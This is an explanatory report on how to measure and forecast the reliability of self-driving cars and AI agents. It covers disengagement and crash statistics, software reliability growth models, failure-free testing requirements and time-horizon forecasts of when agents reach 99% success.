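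These problems make it hard to compare two companies, or one company in two different years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, that nobody should base a safety claim on the trend in disengagements, even a steady one. They think a forecast of disengagements, which researchers usually make with reliability growth models (explained in the next section), can help a company plan its testing. But people commit several fallacies when they use the forecast to decide whether a car is safe.

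Disengagements can become rarer while dangerous failures become more common. For example, a car might have 100 disengagements in a million miles, with the driver preventing a crash in five of them. An update then halves the number of disengagements by removing needless alarms, but it also makes the car overconfident at unusual junctions, so the driver now prevents a crash in ten of the remaining 50. The distance between disengagements has doubled, but without a driver the car would crash ten times in a million miles instead of five.

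As Zhao and colleagues point out, companies update the software and move to new streets as they collect the data, so it is also a mistake to treat the record as if it came from one unchanging car. Many cars have a separate safety system that can stop them when the main software fails. Updating the main software changes which failures that system has to catch, so a good record with the old version may not carry over to the new one.

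Zhao and colleagues also warn that an assumption that looks cautious can produce an overoptimistic result, depending on the question. For example, an assumption that leads to a pessimistic estimate of a car's average failure rate may give too much confidence that the rate is below a legal limit.

The failures that matter most are far rarer than disengagements. Zhao and colleagues consider a target of one fatal crash in ten billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car met this target, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles without a fatal crash, assuming the risk per mile stayed constant. A record of a few hundred thousand miles with 20 takeovers is far too short to show whether a car meets such a target.

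### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system drives the car while the owner watches and stays ready to take over. In July 2025, METR estimated how quickly FSD was improving, using Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps.

METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at a one-hour task. It left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. Then it multiplied the average time between disengagements by 0.69 to get a 50% time horizon, which is correct if a disengagement is equally likely at every moment of driving. For example, a car that averaged 200 miles between disengagements would average five hours between them, giving a horizon of about three and a half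 hours.

The Tesla system's horizon doubled about every 20 months (about 0.6 doublings a year). For software tasks, METR had found a doubling time of seven months over the long run and about four months in 2024, so the Tesla system was improving three to five times more slowly. Self-driving was also the slowest to improve of the fields METR compared. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had much shorter horizons than agents doing software tasks, but their horizons were growing at similar rates.

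The volunteers' data could be biased in either direction. METR notes that owners may use the system only where they know it works. If they learn to avoid its weak spots over time, the estimate will be too high. But if they try harder roads with each new version, it will be too low, as seems to have happened with Waymo's tests. Owners who install a tracking app are also unlikely to be typical.

The Tesla figure is also hard to compare with METR's figures for the other fields because it comes from everyday use, while they all come from benchmarks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, partly because developers can train models on tasks that are easy to run and score, and it does not know whether real work is improving at the same rate. Some of the gap between 20 months and four to seven months may therefore come from comparing real use with tests, rather than driving with software.

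METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but could not calculate a horizon for Waymo because the company does not publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore comes from one company's supervised system and should not be used for self-driving cars in general.

### Counting crashes instead

Once a car carries passengers without a driver, its crashes are more informative than its disengagements. Crash counts do not depend on how nervous a test driver is or on a simulator, and researchers can compare them with the record of human drivers. Waymo publishes such a comparison for its driverless miles, which had reached 170.7 million by December 2025.

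| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% fewer |

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports on a September 2026 update covering 271 million miles. Waymo now puts the reductions at 82% for both injury crashes and airbag deployments, and 95% for serious injuries or deaths. It calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

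Waymo calculates the benchmark by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates by the miles people drive there. For the figures to December 2025, it counted only passenger vehicles and left out motorways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because denser districts tend to have more crashes. The comparison includes every crash of these kinds that involves a moving Waymo, regardless of who caused it.

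People do not report all of their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.65 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% below it, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

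An independent study also found a large advantage for Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes research on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate for people as 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. For injury crashes, the difference was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate.

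The results vary widely between cities. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and use different benchmarks. In Waymo's data, the human crash rate in San Francisco is nearly four times the rate in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate is only about a third higher. The size of Waymo's advantage in a city therefore depends heavily on the estimated crash rate of human drivers there.

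Critics have mostly objected to the data. Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, mentions safety advocates who call it incomplete. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stresses that crash records are much harder to sort through for self-driving cars than for human drivers. IIHS agrees that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

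The benchmark also averages in drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it means that replacing a typical human-driven mile with a Waymo mile makes the road safer, but not necessarily that the car drives better than an alert, experienced person.

Even 271 million miles are too few to show that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. The RAND Corporation similarly concluded, in a report quoted by Consumer Watchdog, that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions. The serious-injury figure is stronger evidence, but it also rests on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three such crashes, where 58 would be expected at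 the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The crash record shows no doubling time like the one in the early disengagement reports. Waymo's published percentages imply about 122 injury crashes in the first 170.7 million driverless miles and about 63 in the next 100 million. The rate fell from 0.71 to about 0.63 per million miles, a difference small enough to be chance. Waymo's crash rate was already well below the human benchmark and the company kept adding new areas, so a steady rate may hide some improvement.

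### From a test drive to a paid ride

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Karpathy took his perfect ride around 2014. California first allowed tests without a driver in April 2018. At the end of that year, Waymo began a taxi service in Arizona, at first with employees at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 11 years after the project began and about six years after Karpathy's ride.

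Waymo then extended its public driverless service to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. It added Atlanta in 2025 (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). In California, Waymo needed separate permission to charge for rides. The state's utilities commission let it charge for rides with a safety driver in February 2022 and for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023.

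Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco the year after its distance between disengagements fell to 8,000 miles, so it evidently based the decision on other evidence. Driverless travel was still uncommon after the first driverless rides. Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024.

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in the state, so a count of driverless miles overstates how much travel they provide.

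Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. In California, a company needs a deployment permit to charge for driverless rides, and only Waymo has one, according to the State Assembly's paper from June 2026. In China, Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, two years after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Pony.ai once tested in California but has since moved its operations to China.

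A driverless car may still get help from a person elsewhere. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who controls the car from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice while it drives itself. For example, an assistant might confirm that the car can pass a lorry parked across its lane. Such advice does not switch off the autonomous mode, so it never counted as a disengagement. It will not appear in the new immobilisation reports either, unless the car gets stuck and someone has to drive it.

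Waymo's crash rates therefore describe the car together with the staff who support it. This doesn't matter to a passenger who wants to arrive safely, but a forecaster needs to know how many cars each assistant supports. A service with one assistant for every two cars still needs half as many people as a service with a driver in every car, while one with an assistant for every 50 cars needs only 2% as many.

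## Models of how software becomes reliable

Waymo drove 352,000 test miles in California in 2017 and nearly 3.7 million in 2023, so it had about ten times as many chances to find faults in 2023. Engineers who study software reliability therefore usually measure progress by exposure, in hours, miles or tasks, instead of by calendar time. Each of their reliability growth models implies how much more exposure is needed to add the next "nine" of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold, and these amounts differ enormously between models.

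### Use, failure and repair

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure occurs when the defect makes the program do something wrong. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. For example, a payroll program that mishandles 29 February works correctly until the next leap year.

The models all describe the same cycle. People use a program until it fails, engineers find and fix the fault, and people use the new version until it fails too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the result as a series of programs and a series of times between failures. The payroll program might run for 10 hours before its first failure, 30 hours before its second and 100 hours before its third. A growth model fits a curve to these times and extends it to the latest version, which has not failed yet.

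### Three prices for a nine

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed one of the simplest models and applied it to real software failure data. Their model treats all faults as equally likely to cause a failure. If a program starts with *a* faults, and each causes failures at a rate *b* until someone repairs it, the failure rate after an amount of use *t* is

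*ab* exp(−*bt*)

For example, a program with 100 faults that each cause one failure per 1,000 hours will at first fail about once every 10 hours. After 2,300 hours, engineers will have found about 90 of the faults, and the program will fail about once every 100 hours. After another 2,300 hours, about one fault will remain, and the program will fail about once every 1,000 hours. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate takes the same additional exposure, 2.3/*b*, where *b* is the failure rate of each fault and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

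Musa and Okumoto proposed a different curve in 1984:

*λ*₀ / (1 + *λ*₀*θt*)

Here *λ*₀ is the initial failure rate, and *θ* is roughly the proportion by which each repair lowers the current rate. If each repair removes 2% of the remaining failure rate, a nine takes about 115 repairs. A program that starts with one failure every 10 hours would need 4,500 hours of use for its first nine, 45,000 more for its second and 450,000 more for its third. Each nine takes the same number of repairs, but the failures that prompt them become rarer. In the long run, each additional nine multiplies the total exposure required by about ten.

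Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which six programs roughly followed this pattern. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curves imply that each repair removed 42% to 97% of the remaining failure rate, depending on the program.

The third model was first developed for machines. *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (Duane, 1964) reported that several complex systems had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. According to a reliability manual from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), they included aircraft generators, a jet engine and hydro-mechanical devices. When Duane plotted the average time between failures against total test time on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line. NIST notes that many other engineers have since seen similar results.

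A straight line on such a plot means that the failure rate is proportional to a power of total exposure, *t*^(−*α*). Duane used the average failure rate, which is total failures divided by total time. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* describes a later statistical version that applies the power law to the current failure rate. If *α* is 0.5, the current rate is half of Duane's average, because the average still includes the early failures. In either version, total exposure must grow to 10^(1/*α*) times its present value to add a nine of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold. If *α* is 0.5, that is 100 times.

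| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Power law, *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use after one more nine | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Total use after two more | 19,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 10 million hours |
| Total use after three more | 28,000 hours | 1 million hours | 1 billion hours |
| Failures during each nine, compared with the previous nine | a tenth as many | the same number | ten times as many |
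| Years per nine if total use doubles yearly | 3.3, then 0.9, then 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

*Illustrative calculation for a program that has already had 1,000 hours of use. It sets the Goel-Okumoto curve so that the first nine takes 9,000 more hours, and uses the long-run form of the Musa-Okumoto curve.*

The last row converts exposure into time. If *α* is 0.5, adding a nine takes a hundredfold increase in total exposure, or 6.6 doublings. That takes about 6.6 years if total exposure doubles every year, and two years if it grows tenfold a year. Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work would match the Goel-Okumoto model if "work" means hours of use, but the Musa-Okumoto model if it means repairs.

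### Why later nines cost more

Later nines of reliability usually take more work because faults differ in how often they cause failures. One fault may cause a failure every day and another once in a century. Engineers tend to find the most frequent causes of failure first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one improves reliability less.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A power law through those two points has an *α* of about 0.53, so adding a nine would take about 80 times the total test time. This is one program, but Littlewood and Strigini write that they have consistently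 seen diminishing returns in their work.

The amount of use needed to gain another nine of reliability depends on how many faults a program has that rarely cause failures. Faults can be sorted into bands by whether each causes a failure about every 10 hours, every 100 hours, every 1,000 hours and so on. Ten times as much use lets engineers clear roughly one more band. If every band contains the same number of faults, clearing one cuts the failure rate about tenfold, as in the long run of the Musa-Okumoto model. If each band contains about three times as many faults as the one before, clearing one cuts the failure rate only about threefold. Another nine then takes 100 times as much use, as in the power law with *α* at 0.5. In the Goel-Okumoto model, all the faults are in a single band.

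Real programs can have many faults that each rarely cause an error. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. One user would probably never see such a fault, but if 10,000 copies ran continuously, each of these faults would cause about two errors a year.

Agents that do open-ended work probably encounter many kinds of rare problems, which would make the later nines of reliability hard to reach. But nobody has sorted agents' faults by size, so it isn't clear which curve their reliability would follow.

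### What the models take for granted

Most of the models assume that every repair works and adds no new faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that models can easily allow for repairs that do nothing, but that repairs that make the program worse are much harder to include, since there is no limit to how much worse it could become. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

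The models also assume that people keep using the system in the same way. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from test results at the other. Waymo's move to busier streets violated this assumption. Users would also violate it if they gave an agent harder work as they came to trust it.

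Finally, engineers can repair only the faults whose failures someone notices. Suppose a tenth of an agent's failures are wrong figures in reports that nobody checks. If engineers repaired every fault they knew about, the recorded failure rate would fall to zero, but the true rate would fall only tenfold, a gain of one nine. Crashes and error messages are easy to count, so a growth curve based on them can make an agent look much more reliable than it is.

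### Fitting the models to Waymo's record

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. After each disengagement, it used every model to predict the distance to the next one, then compared the predictions with the actual distances.

The researchers tested each model by checking whether events happened as often as it predicted. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, then across many such predictions, the disengagement should come within the predicted distance about 30% of the time. If it does so far more often, disengagements are coming sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic.

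Most of the models failed this test. Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic, as one would expect if Waymo's cars had many small faults. Two models that allow for faults of different sizes, Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall, were too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto came closest to the right probabilities.

The researchers then recalibrated the models, using each model's past errors to correct its next prediction. If disengagements have regularly come sooner than a model predicted, for example, recalibration shortens its later predictions. Recalibration removed most of the bias from most of the models and brought their predictions closer together, although Musa-Okumoto, which needed little correction, became slightly too pessimistic. Goel-Okumoto remained the most optimistic. From the 400th disengagement onwards, it also predicted less accurately than the other four models compared in detail, which did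 about equally well.

The best estimate at the end of the record was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at random, that corresponds to an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, which fits the 11,017 miles that Waymo reported for 2018. The models therefore described reliability at that time well. One weakness of the test is that Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the researchers had to place the disengagements at random points within each month. They repeated the random placement to check whether it affected the results.

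Predicting several years ahead is harder. From 2015 to 2018, Waymo's total disengagements divided by its total miles followed a power law closely, with *α* at about 0.65. At that rate, a nine would take about 35 times the total mileage. Extended to 2025, the curve gives at least 32,000 miles between disengagements, whereas the actual figure was 19,234. Extending the yearly trend over the same four years would have given about 1.8 million miles. (These figures are calculated from the yearly totals in the previous section. The 32,000 is a minimum because that table leaves out some years of driving.)

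The power law came much closer because it assumes that progress slows as the miles add up. It was still too optimistic, probably because it could not account for Waymo's move to harder streets. One company's record cannot show that measuring by exposure always gives better forecasts.

### Four companies compared

California's reports later became more detailed, giving the date of each disengagement and the monthly mileage of each car. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used the reports from December 2017 to November 2019 to compare four companies. They fitted three standard curves and a flexible one whose shape could follow the data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reanalyzed the same records in September 2026 with a simpler model, in which each company's disengagements per mile change by a constant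 percentage every month.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Pony.ai | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 123 | 304 | 23 | 32 |
| Test miles | 2.71 million | 1.28 million | 191,000 | 98,000 |
| Disengagements | 224 | 154 | 43 | 58 |
| Best-fitting standard curve | Gompertz | Gompertz | Weibull | Musa-Okumoto, with no improvement |
| Monthly change in rate | −2.1% | −7.0% | −13.6% | +0.8% |
| Overdispersion | 2.03 | 1.09 | 2.99 | 1.12 |
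| Years per nine at that pace | 9 (3.7 to never) | 2.7 (2.0 to 4.0) | 1.3 (0.8 to 3.0) | no improvement |

*The first four rows come from Hong and colleagues, and the next two from* Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. The last row is calculated from its monthly estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.*

Overdispersion measures how much more the monthly counts vary than they would if disengagements occurred independently at the predicted rate. A value of 1 means no extra variation. Waymo's value of 2.03 means its counts had about twice the expected variance, perhaps because bad months came in clusters or the company changed its cars or routes. Waymo seemed to be improving slightly until the researchers accounted for this extra variation, which makes the trend less certain. They then could not rule out that Waymo had made no progress, and they recommended further monitoring instead of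 a claim of improvement.

Pony.ai's fast improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Its estimated disengagement rate fell from about 10 to 0.1 per thousand miles, but the starting figure depends on two cars that had driven very little. Hong and colleagues found that all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from those two cars.

Curves that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different forecasts of how long another nine will take. For Waymo, the Gompertz curve, in which the failure rate eventually falls by a constant percentage per day, fitted only slightly better than Musa-Okumoto. Counting from November 2019, the Gompertz curve predicts another nine in about three years, and the Musa-Okumoto curve in at least 18. (Both figures are calculated from the published formulas and estimates, which measure progress in days, with an adjustment for mileage.)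 Waymo did not gain a nine in three years. In 2023 it reported 17,311 miles between disengagements, slightly fewer than the roughly 20,000 implied by the fitted rate for the end of 2019.

The flexible curve fitted Waymo's and Pony.ai's data much better than any of the standard ones, so the companies' failure rates did not fall smoothly. Hong and colleagues also found almost no differences between cars of the same company. If that is because the cars share their software, a company can learn from its whole fleet at once and fix a problem in every car with one update, though a bad update would also reach every car.

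### Retraining instead of repairing

A programmer can fix how the payroll program handles 29 February by changing a few lines and leaving the rest alone. A neural network has no such lines to change, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers. Retraining it to fix one mistake can change how it behaves in unrelated situations.

Retraining might therefore remove a whole class of faults at once, and reliability would then improve faster than a growth model predicts. It might also bring back old faults or create new ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures. The classifier's accuracy could fall and then recover, instead of rising steadily.

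The growth models cannot give early warning of a bad change. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update could greatly increase a car's failure rate, and the forecast would stay the same until the next failure. A good record of past forecasts does not help, because the forecast that matters is for the newest version.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats each retraining, and each change to an agent's rules or permissions, as a repair whose effect engineers should measure by comparing failures before and after. It also warns that test evidence stops being valid when the model or its tools change. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues instead give the old and new versions separate failure rates and let an assessor state how strongly evidence about one should count for the other. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the new version is no less reliable than the old one.

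Duane's rule may apply to retrained systems better than the other models do, because it does not refer to individual faults. His data came from machines that engineers were redesigning, and a redesign, like retraining, can change many things at once. But the rule describes how a development team's work tends to turn out over time, and is little help in judging the safety of any one version.

### Proving that a failure rate is low

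Anyone who wants to trust the current version needs evidence about that version. The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure. If a system fails with probability *p* per trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a rate of *p* would pass only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives

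*n* = −ln 0.05 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*

A claim of 99.9% reliability requires 3,000 failure-free tasks, and a claim of 99.99% requires 30,000. If one task fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p* tasks, where *p* is the claimed failure rate, and a second failure raises it to 6.3/*p*. These figures apply only if the system stays the same, so strictly, a company that retrains its agent every month has to restart the count every month.

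The RAND Corporation used this method to calculate that a company's self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

That number doesn't account for anything the company knew before it started driving. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such knowledge could help. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because it has a simple, well-tested backup system that can stop it safely. To be cautious, they assign the other 10% to the possibility that is hardest to rule out, that the car is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver.

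The assessor then starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car and wants odds of 19 to 1, which is the same as 95% confidence. The evidence has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds have to move from 9 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour, a 171-fold change. That takes 476 million miles, more than RAND's method requires.

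Prior knowledge can thus save three-quarters of the driving or add nearly three-quarters to it. The saving is real only if the assessor has good grounds for the 90%, and Zhao and colleagues say that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars is an unsolved problem. With this method, the assessor also cannot claim that the car exceeds the original target of being a hundred times safer, however far it drives without a death.

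### The limits that software engineers found

Littlewood and Strigini give a rule of thumb for someone with no prior opinion of a system's reliability. If the system has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. By this rule, an agent that has worked for a month without a mistake has an even chance of making one in the next month.

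Safety-critical systems often need to be far more reliable than such evidence can show. Airliners need fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same rule, someone with no prior opinion would need to watch a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to expect an even chance that it would run for another billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and the developer's track record, and concluded that even all of it together would not be enough to show this level of reliability.

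Butler and Finelli asked whether growth models could shorten testing, since a model can predict a low failure rate that nobody has observed. They assumed that the curves for the six programs described earlier would hold down to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. A growth model does not remove the need for long testing, because engineers still have to encounter the rare faults before they can repair them.

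Both papers concern extreme requirements, and neither dismisses growth models for ordinary ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought the models often gave accurate predictions for modest levels of reliability. The three to five nines that Rabanser and colleagues want from agents in high-stakes work are well within what testing can demonstrate, provided that an error in one task can do only limited damage. An agent that could cause a disaster would need a much lower rate of that kind of failure.

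### Trials on the road and in test environments

Butler and Finelli also found an exception that favours agents. Testing takes less time when a tester can run trials faster than the system faces them in use. With the same one-in-a-billion requirement and a tenth of a second per test, they calculated a testing time of 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, and 1.32 years for one that handles a single input a day.

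Driving is close to the unfavourable end, because a car makes decisions continuously and a mile on a public road takes as long in a test as in service. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would need more than ten years to cover RAND's 275 million miles. Agents can work in copies of their environment, such as a simulated office with invented customers, and a developer can run many at once. If each task took ten minutes, a hundred agents could complete 3,000 tasks in five hours, and the 300,000 tasks needed to support 99.999% reliability in about three weeks. (Both comparisons are illustrative and assume no failures.)

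Cars have the advantage that their trials are real. Waymo had also simulated more than ten billion miles of driving by 2020, but simulated miles are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The same is true of testing an agent in a simulated office. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that the limit was now whether people could trust the test environment and the method of judging the results.

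Judging an agent's results may be the harder part. If the grader misses half of the failures, 3,000 tasks with no recorded failures support a reliability of 99.8% rather than 99.9%. The tasks also have to be as varied as the agent's real work.

Records from real use would help with both problems, but hardly any are public. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, set up a public collection of failure data for AI systems because companies usually keep such data to themselves. The collection includes the disengagements analysed above, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that it has no records for agents built on language models. Public lists of agents' failures exist, but they do not give the number of tasks or hours in which the failures occurred, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate or fit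 a growth curve.

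## How many years unreliability adds to a forecast

Time horizons offer a way to express unreliability in years. Agents that now succeed at a task half the time will succeed 99% of the time once their 99% horizon reaches the length of today's 50% horizon. The wait is the number of doublings between today's 99% and 50% horizons, multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

### From doublings to months

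Suppose the best agent completes half of all 16-hour tasks but reaches 99% success only on tasks of 15 minutes. Sixteen hours is 64 times as long as 15 minutes, or six doublings. If horizons double every four months, agents will complete 99% of 16-hour tasks in 24 months. In general,

delay = log₂(*H*₅₀ / *H*ₛ) × doubling time

where *H*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and *H*ₛ is the horizon at the success rate that the task requires.

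The number of doublings depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Reaching 99% success takes about 6.1 doublings with a constant hazard, 7.7 on METR's log-logistic curve (with its average slope of 0.6 per doubling) and 10.2 on the Weibull curve (with *k* at 0.6).

| Doubling time | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (software tasks, recent trend) | 24 months | 31 months | 41 months |
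| 7 months (software tasks, 2019 to 2025) | 43 months | 54 months | 71 months |
| 20 months (Tesla's supervised driving) | 122 months | 153 months | 204 months |

*Wait between 50% and 99% success on tasks of the same length. Calculated from the formulas, assuming that the doubling time and the shape of the curve stay the same.*

The doubling time affects the wait more than the choice of curve does. Increasing the doubling time from four months to 20 multiplies the wait by five, while switching from a constant hazard to the Weibull curve multiplies it by only 1.7. METR assumed a constant hazard when it calculated Tesla's horizons, so the figure in the last row that best matches its method is 122 months, or about ten years.

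Assuming a constant hazard and a seven-month doubling time, Ord estimated in 2025 that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does. The estimated lag behind the 50% horizon is about two years for the 90% horizon, four for the 99% horizon and six for the 99.9% horizon, and each further nine of reliability adds another two years.

With a constant hazard, adding a nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. That is 23 months at Ord's doubling time but 13 months at the recent one. On the Weibull curve, it takes 5.5 doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace. Ord's estimate of two years per nine could therefore still be about right, even though horizons now grow faster than he assumed.

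The method also gives dates that people can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. At four months per doubling, agents should reach a 99% success rate on one-hour tasks between early 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the curve. For the week-long tasks that GPT-6 Astra completes half the time, the same calculation gives late 2028 to spring 2030. Both ranges apply only to tasks like METR's.

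One such date has already passed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That gap of about eight months is within the 7 to 11 months that the three curves predict. This only weakly supports the method, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly.

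### What would break the method

Small errors in the horizons barely change the forecast, because the method counts doublings. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) guessed that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and could not rule out 50% longer. A 20% increase is about a quarter of a doubling, which takes about one month at the recent pace.

Large errors in the slope matter. At the recent pace, the slopes that Zhao reported for single models imply a wait of 25 months for o3 but 44 for Claude Opus 4.6. The starting date is also uncertain. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate's confidence interval covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress.

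The method also assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. Ord notes that Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. If the 99% horizon doubled every five months instead of every four, the shortest wait for 99% success would rise from 24 months to 31.

The forecast also depends on how long fast growth lasts. Some forecasters attribute the recent pace to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They expect growth to slow once that spending makes up a large share of the total. If horizons doubled every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, the 24-month wait would become 34 months.

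A horizon for software tasks is also the wrong starting point for most other work. In July 2025, METR found that agents operating a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than agents doing software and reasoning tasks. That is a lag of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. Chess is another example of how misleading a single field can be. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports a colleague's calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days.

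Ho also points out that some failures have little to do with reliability. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and language models write fluent ones, but people still write their own. A model asked to follow up on last week's meeting lacks information about what people said there and what its user wants from them. Greater reliability would not help until someone gave the model that information.

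The few figures from real work suggest a longer wait than METR's tasks do. Agents at OpenAI seem to have a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, and Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Those horizons are more than three doublings apart, while the three curves put them 1.6 to 2.7 apart. A log-logistic curve through both points would put 99% success nearly four years behind 50% success at the recent pace. (This is a rough calculation, since Naam's figure is indirect and some of the requests may have been impossible.)

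### Why the wait could be long

People are very reliable in dangerous work. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance noted that Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability. Similar arithmetic gave one fatal mistake per billion opportunities for airline pilots and one per 60 million for cosmetic surgeons.

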